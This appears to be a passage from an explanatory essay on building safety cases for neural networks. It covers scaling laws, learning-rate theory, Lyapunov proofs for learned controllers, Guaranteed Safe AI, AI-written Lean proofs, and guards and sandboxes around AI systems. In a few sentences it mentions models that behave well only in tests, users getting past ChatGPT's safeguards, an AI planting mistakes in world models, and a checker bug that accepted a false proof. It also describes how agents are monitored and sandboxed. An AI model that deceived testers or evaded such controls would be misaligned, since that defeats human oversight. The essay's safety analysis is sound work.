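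Simon and colleagues count this among the simple empirical laws, one of five bodies of work that they think point towards a theory:

- solvable models, such as networks without ReLUs, where theorists can sometimes calculate the whole course of training;
- limits, such as an infinitely wide network, which play the same role as the infinite number of particles behind the ideal gas law;
- simple empirical laws relating one measurable average to another;
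- theories of hyperparameters, which are the settings developers choose, such as the step size η, also called the learning rate;
- universal phenomena, as when image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to the natural sciences. Learning mechanics is the physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies features and circuits, is the biology. They also mention a psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Most of the dangerous acts that worry people fall under psychology. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics works at too low a level to explain by itself what a network's behaviour means, so a safety case would also need theories connecting the levels.

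### A scaling law for loss

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A common scaling law for it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

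In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the number of weights would shrink the middle term by 21 per cent and lower the loss by less than 0.02.

Laws like this can predict loss very well. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The fitted constants are less certain. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024, they got a value of about 1.82 for E. The two versions of the law differ by only about 0.04 in the loss they predict for Chinchilla, but by 0.13 for a model with unlimited weights and data.

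No one can yet reliably calculate the exponents α and β in advance. Simon and colleagues say the exponents probably reflect structure in the data, and perhaps also the architecture and update rule. They point out that Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began as unexplained regularities.

### Learning rates for wider networks

Trying out learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and convert it. The conversion has the form

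η = η₀ · width^c

where η₀ stays the same for every width and theory supplies the exponent c. To see where c comes from, suppose that a neuron adds up n inputs of size about 1, and that each update changes every incoming weight by about η. (Adam, a popular update rule for language models, does roughly this.) Training chooses the changes so that they mostly push the sum in the same direction, so the sum moves by about ηn. In a network twice as wide, the same η would move it twice as far. Dividing η by the width cancels this effect, so c is −1 for these weights. If the best rate is 0.01 at a width of 256, it should be about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192.

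Other layers need different exponents. Simon and colleagues report that, among scalings where training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged, only two kinds of behaviour are possible at infinite width: the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or change. Useful networks have to learn features, so developers choose the exponents that let the features change, a scheme called μP.

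Greg Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by tuning a model with 40 million weights and using its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory, which describes the limit of infinite width, doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

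This is probably the best example so far of theory replacing trial and error in training. But developers can see a badly chosen learning rate in the loss, often early in a run, and they can't detect a rare dangerous behaviour that way.

### Physical laws and regularities of training

Engineers know the conditions under which the melting point of a warhead's weak link holds, and that value applies to the particular piece of material in each warhead.

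A scaling law can predict the loss of an individual model surprisingly well, not just the average over many training runs. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Repeating the same training recipe from different initial weights produces different final weights but usually almost the same loss.

Behaviour may not repeat as consistently, because the same training can produce different mechanisms, as it did in the networks that combined reorderings. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that large networks tend to develop similar internal representations, which would help engineers apply findings from one model to another. They also say that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

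A bigger problem is that nobody has established the conditions under which scaling laws hold, so developers may discover a law's limits only when a prediction fails. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be "explicit about what it cannot" describe, as mature physics is.

Learning mechanics deals in averages, which isn't a flaw in itself. Gas pressure is an average over an enormous number of molecules, and engineers rely on it when lives are at stake. But physics also gives the whole distribution of molecular speeds, so we can calculate how many molecules exceed any given speed. Learning mechanics has nothing comparable for a language model's outputs, so it can predict an average but not much about the extremes.

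### Why a predicted loss doesn't bound rare acts

Suppose a law predicts a model's loss to within 0.01. A second model is identical except on one text in a thousand, where its loss is higher by 10 per token, meaning the probability it gives each correct token is about 22,000 times lower. Its average loss is only 0.01 higher, so the prediction fits both models. To detect the same difference on one text in a billion, the law would have to be accurate to 0.00000001.

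A dangerous act doesn't necessarily raise the loss. If the training data includes a fraudster's emails, a model that predicts them well has a lower loss than one that doesn't.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is also only part of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

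Even capability can change a lot without the loss changing. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were also close in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, slightly overstates the problem when he says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, because OpenAI did use smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems. But a success rate on a chosen set of problems is an average, as loss is, and a safety case has to cover acts that nobody has tested for.

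### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes what happens when developers make a model larger without changing the rest of the training recipe, but in practice they keep improving the recipe too.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

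With a fixed recipe and steady growth in weights (N) and data (D), the formula instead predicts that the curve will gradually flatten, because each doubling removes the same share of a shrinking term. Some researchers allow for better recipes by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. But a constant rate doesn't produce a sudden bend either, unless developers also start scaling up much faster.

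The pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made a few larger runs. This is plausible, though gw presents it only as the default that other explanations must improve on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

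Other evidence shows how much recipes matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Small experiments can also mislead developers about a new training recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some innovations help barely at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a change multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs that use 100,000 times as much computation.

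This doesn't refute scaling laws, because a developer who knows the new recipe can fit a new law on small models before a big run, as an engineer would test a new alloy before building with it. But the developer would have to redo any safety case that relied on the old constants, and the old law would not have predicted the change.

The figures may still be useful for safety. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released them, proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support this but warn that companies could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite loss on ordinary text.

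### The case that a theory is possible

Simon and colleagues respond to several reasons for doubting that deep learning will ever have a fundamental theory. One is that researchers have already tried for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that experiments on them give quick answers, and that major sciences have usually taken decades too. Another is that language models are far too complicated, to which they reply that theories of small pieces are already useful, as with learning rates. A third is that researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both, since a network's structure comes largely from its training data.

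These are good reasons to expect more laws, but weaker reasons to expect laws about harm, because knowing the right learning rate for a model does little to help anyone predict when it will deceive a user.

They also think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory, and expect human experts to stay involved. That prediction looks weaker than it did in April 2026, because an OpenAI model has since refuted one of ARC's conjectures about estimating network outputs. Their more convincing reply is that a theory people can follow would help them oversee AI systems.

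Simon and colleagues hope a theory of training will help safety mainly by giving interpretability a firmer basis. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, that circuits occupy only a small part of a network, and that complex behaviour is built from simpler mechanisms. A theory of training could show when and why these assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues also argue that regulators need to know which variables matter, because it is hard to regulate a technology that no one can clearly describe.

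Learning mechanics could also help with two problems that stopped other approaches. Compact proofs become weak because researchers have no reason to expect leftover errors to cancel, and ARC has no rule for updating its advice as training changes the weights. A theory of the statistics of trained weights might supply both the reason and the rule. This may be the best way for learning mechanics to contribute to a safety case, although no such theory exists yet for realistic networks.

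### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory has much the same goal as learning mechanics but starts from Bayesian statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how sharply a solution depends on its weights. The share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a single weight w with loss w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom of the curve is flatter and λ is only 1/4. With n training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

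F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's loss on those examples. The second term penalises complexity, much as description length does in a compression bound. Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 than a simple one but a λ higher by 5. The simple one wins until 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. After that, the theory predicts a switch to the complex one.

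Liam Carroll and colleagues reported a switch like this in 2025. They trained small transformers to read pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule from a fixed list, then predict the next answer. When the list was neither very short nor very long, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a statistical method that works for linear rules in general, and later specialised in the rules on the list. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ during training and found that the results fitted a shifting trade-off between loss and complexity.

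The explanation isn't a derivation, because the formula describes Bayesian learning from a growing number of examples, while real training adjusts one set of weights step by step. The finding is still a useful warning for safety engineers, because the transformers lost a more general method while they improved on the rules they trained on. An engineer who tested them on new rules halfway through training would have been wrong about how the finished networks handle new rules.

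## Specifications, world models and guards around the network

A neural network outputs numbers, which cause harm only when something acts on them, such as a heating coil, a rudder or a person who takes a chatbot's advice. A safety claim therefore needs a specification of what counts as harm and a world model that describes what the outputs will cause, neither of which can be read off the network's weights.

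A specification and a world model are both easy to write for a heating coil, since the wire mustn't overheat and physics gives its temperature for any current. Nobody has either for a chatbot. Machines whose motion physics describes well fall between these cases, and engineers have extended proofs about learned networks furthest into the physical world with these machines.

### Stability of a learned controller

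Suppose x measures how far a drone has tilted from level, in arbitrary units. If nothing corrects the tilt, it grows by half in each time step. A learned controller with two ReLU neurons applies a correction u:

next tilt = 1.5x + u, where u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

When the tilt x is between −1 and 1, the correction is exactly −x, so each step halves the tilt. Outside that range the motors are at full power and can correct by only 1 unit, so a tilt x above 1 becomes 1.5x − 1.

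No one can follow every possible flight to show that the drone levels out. In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this problem. His method uses a function V that gives each state a number, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. It has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else;
- from every other state in the region where V is below some limit c, the next step makes V smaller.

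A state that starts in the region can't leave it, because V would have to rise. If V and the dynamics are continuous and the region is bounded, the state also gets ever closer to the target.

For the drone, V can be the size of the tilt, |x|. Tilts up to 1 halve at every step. A larger tilt of size x becomes 1.5x − 1, which is less than x exactly when x is less than 2. The conditions therefore hold for c = 2, and every tilt smaller than 2 shrinks toward zero. A tilt of 2.2 grows to 2.3, then to 2.45, and the drone flips over.

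A verifier checks the second condition by chaining the controller, the dynamics and V into one long calculation and proving that

V(next state) − V(state) < 0

for every state in the region except the target. Here every part consists of ReLUs and simple sums, so this is an ordinary question for bound propagation with splitting.

VNN-COMP 2026 included questions of this kind about a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in two dimensions. According to Ladner and colleagues, training produced both the controller and V. This doesn't weaken the proof, because its conditions don't depend on how V was found. The tools had to check randomly chosen rings, c₁ < V < c₂, which exclude the target, where V can't fall any further.

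The equations of motion for a quadrotor contain sines and cosines. The benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers only have to handle ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the learned controller together with a learned approximation of the quadrotor's motion.

Engineers can allow for the approximation if they know how wrong it can be. Suppose the real next tilt may differ from the calculated one by up to 0.1. The calculated fall in V then has to be more than 0.1 to guarantee that V really falls. In the small example, V falls by 0.5|x| for tilts up to 1 and by 1 − 0.5|x| beyond, so it falls by enough whenever the tilt is between 0.2 and 1.8. From any tilt in that range, the drone moves towards level, and once the tilt is within 0.2 it stays there. Because of the error, the engineers can guarantee this for a smaller range of starting tilts, and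 they can no longer guarantee that the drone becomes perfectly level.

Someone still has to justify the 0.1. A verifier may be able to limit how far the small network departs from the equations, but the limit on how far an actual drone, with a worn propeller in a gusty wind, departs from those equations has to come from physics and measurement. Even so, this is about as close as anyone has come to a warhead-style argument for a learned network. The law is mechanics, the known structure is the weights, and the safety claim is that the drone stays inside the region.

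Physics can also supply the specification. Another benchmark in the competition concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. Its proposers extended each network to calculate how far its prediction violates physical and engineering constraints, such as the requirement that power balance at each junction. The verifier then has to prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. Nobody had to label examples of good grids, because the constraints were already known.

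### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building advanced AI systems around arguments of the same form. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
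- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the drone, the world model is the equation for the next tilt, the specification is the region, and the verifier is the program that checks V. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution.

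Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Attackers may always be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive model could behave well only in tests. Powerful AI will also change the world it works in, so they think developers should assume distribution shift will happen. They want AI to develop as bridge-building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory, fewer than 0.4 per cent collapsed per decade.

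Harm is harder to define than a bridge collapse. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to require that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a person, which needs formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for each and admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. Their suggestions include defining harm separately for each setting and using several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

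One natural definition of harm compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This works for a program that recommends deliveries to a warehouse. But if an autopilot does nothing in mid-flight, the aircraft may crash, so almost any behaviour would look harmless by comparison. Designers therefore have to choose the baseline carefully, because they can't derive it mathematically.

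### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson, the best-known critic of these proposals, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his main objections and answers them.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a formal guarantee that covered bugs in its code but not the landing, or even a defective transistor in its computer. He expects proofs about AI to be similarly limited, applying at best to rough approximations of the world over short periods. He adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the starting state of everything relevant.

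The reply is that although a model is never the same as the world, it only needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for much that couldn't. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature.

The drone example shows that this can work. Suppose engineers know only that an uncorrected tilt grows by a factor between 1.4 and 1.6 in each step. At the worst factor, a tilt x above 1 becomes 1.6x − 1, which is less than x as long as x is below about 1.67. So every tilt below 1.67 dies away for any factor in that range, even if the factor changes between steps. But if the true factor is 1.8, the drone can flip over from a tilt of 1.3, even though the proof is still mathematically valid.

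To guard against such mistakes, the reply recommends monitoring the running system and switching to a more cautious backup if observations depart from the model. This is sensible for a drone, which usually shows signs of trouble before it fails, but less helpful if the first departure from the model is the disaster.

Dickson also doubts that anyone will prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating an entire human body. The reply proposes checking only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This check is cautious enough that it would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. Still, proving that a virus can't enter cells wouldn't rule out every harm from synthetic DNA, since a gene for a toxin can be dangerous without any virus.

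Dickson's complaint that advocates promise failure rates of zero is weaker. The definition allows for probabilities, so it covers a proof that something happens at most 1 per cent of the time. Advocates accept that guarantees may not extend far into the future but argue that they can still be useful. In one design, called black-box simplex, a sophisticated controller flies the machine while a simple backup controller stands by. The verifier has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, the machine will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. If it can't show this, the backup takes over.

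The reply's most important concession is that its approach suits only some problems. It recommends the approach for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do. It also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, so the two sides largely agree about them.

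### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into these ideas. Its programme, which Dalrymple first directed, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

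The plan has since changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a strand to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The strand's £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

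The programme has also moved away from physical applications, at least for now. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it dropped a planned second round of funding for them and is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Earlier physical projects continue to their planned end. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers have interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the chains mathematically, and are now working with industrial partners.

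ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. The change also moves the programme to an area where world models are much easier to build, because software runs mostly among other software whose rules people have written down. An earlier American military programme provides a good precedent. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the formally verified components withstood the attacks.

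### Cheaper proofs

Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs, which took enormous effort. AI has changed this. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days with occasional direction from a researcher. The proof contains 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

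In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had completed the proof again in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They produced a third as much text as the first time, and the finished proof was a seventh as long. They had help at the start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

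This settles part of the argument between Dickson and his opponents. The reply's evidence at the time that AI would soon help was a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent on a benchmark of much smaller theorems. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but thought the harder work came earlier, in modelling and specification, and so far he has been right about both.

Fermat's Last Theorem has an unusually good specification. It fits on one line, and Anthropic could compare its own version with one already in Lean's main mathematical library. No library contains a definition of harm to a person. Ammann similarly argues that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and people will have to examine those most carefully.

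Trust in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a false proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Two ways of running the same code gave different answers, which produced a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's core checker and affected only proofs that relied on Lean's compiler, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard assumptions. An assessor can therefore guard against this kind of trick by reading the short list of assumptions rather than 13 million lines.

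The reply also describes how AI assistants might suggest parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences of a specification. People would still have to understand and approve the result, because an AI system could make mistakes in it or even plant them. This requirement rules out training a large network to predict the world and using it as the world model. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety argument must establish what happens to a particular car when its visibility gets worse. Learned models also tend to leave out the assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends.

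Making proofs easier to produce does little to reduce the number of cases that even a well-written verifier must check in a large neural network. It helps most with ordinary programs that have a clear purpose, such as guards.

### A guard on a learned drone

Bloomfield and Rushby let a guard overrule the network. The guard needs a world model to determine when to do so. They divide this model into a local model, which records where things are now, and a domain model, which describes how things move.

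One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft with a learned controller, which counts as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system provides the local model, and an ordinary guidance system can take over the controls. Suppose the aircraft is a drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the guard needs half a second to react, and the navigation system may be wrong by 5 metres. The guard then has to take over at a distance of

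20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) + 5 = 10 + 40 + 5 = 55 metres

This calculation uses mechanics with a known structure and a clear statement of safety, so it's a traditional first-principles argument. It assumes that the brakes work in the strongest wind the drone will meet and that the network can't block the guard, and engineers know how to examine both assumptions.

A guard can also make the numbers much better. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and Rushby proved a result about pairs of components in which one may be completely free of faults. Suppose the learned controller would fly out of the airspace on one flight in 1,000, and engineers are 99.9 per cent confident that the guard has no faults. The probability of leaving the airspace on a given flight is then at most

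0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

Unlike the warhead calculation, this one doesn't need independent failures, because a storm can't change whether the guard's design contains a fault. Worn-out parts need a separate calculation. Testing could support the controller's figure with about 3,000 flights without a failure, and the guard is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly or prove correct.

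Most of the safety claim is therefore about the guard rather than the network. The 55-metre calculation would be the same if a random number generator flew the drone, although the guard would then interrupt too often for the drone to be useful. The only remaining claim about the network is the one-in-1,000 figure, which comes from testing. The objection about design intent is also much weaker, because the guard has an author, a specification and a reason for every line.

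The specification is narrower too. A drone that stays inside its airspace can still hit somebody who is standing there.

### When the guard has to see

A guard for a self-driving car can use the same mechanics to calculate whether the car could stop in time. But the calculation requires the positions of pedestrians, which no conventional instrument can measure reliably. The local model has to come from cameras, radar and laser scanners, with learned software to interpret their data.

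In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour, about the speed of this one, can brake to a halt in less than three seconds. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle |
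| 5.2 | other |
| 4.2 | vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | bicycle |
| 1.5 | unknown |
| 1.2 | bicycle |

As a result, the car never determined which way she was moving. A guard with a perfect stopping-distance formula would also have failed if it had relied on the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this car combined its sensor data particularly badly. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

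Engineers could give the guard its own, simpler sensors, as in the automatic emergency braking on many ordinary cars. Such a guard is easier to examine, but it detects less. In American tests, emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against cars coming from the side at junctions. Making it more sensitive causes it to brake for no reason. It also doesn't prevent harm that involves no collision, as in the dozens of cases in San Francisco where robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. The guard may not need to understand every situation, since there are only a few possible emergency responses, essentially braking and swerving, but someone would still have to show that it always picks the right one.

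Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for learned perception by changing the task. A driverless shuttle needs it to share the road with pedestrians, but a conventional guard can be enough if the shuttle runs on its own fenced track.

Otherwise engineers have to rely on defence in depth, using several different layers of protection, each of which may catch what the others miss. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such combinations are generally more reliable than a single system, but see no feasible way to show that the layers fail independently. Some scenes are hard to interpret, so several layers may fail on them together. In a San Francisco accident, another car hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a robotaxi, and it's doubtful that anyone's test data included such a case. Littlewood and Rushby's result doesn't help here, because nobody can be confident that a learned perception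 system is free of faults.

With a guard, the car's safety therefore still depends on a claim about a network, but the claim is now about the perception network rather than the driving network. As with the runway detector, nobody can write a full specification for the perception network.

AI agents that work on computers need both sorts of guard. Martin explains that in Anthropic's second Fermat experiment, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The sandbox works like the drone's airspace, since it can block a connection whatever the agent's reason for making it. The agents' output was also easy to check, because Lean can verify a proof no matter who wrote it. If the agents had written a report on a new medicine instead, the sandbox would have contained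 them just as well, but no conventional program could have checked whether the report was honest.
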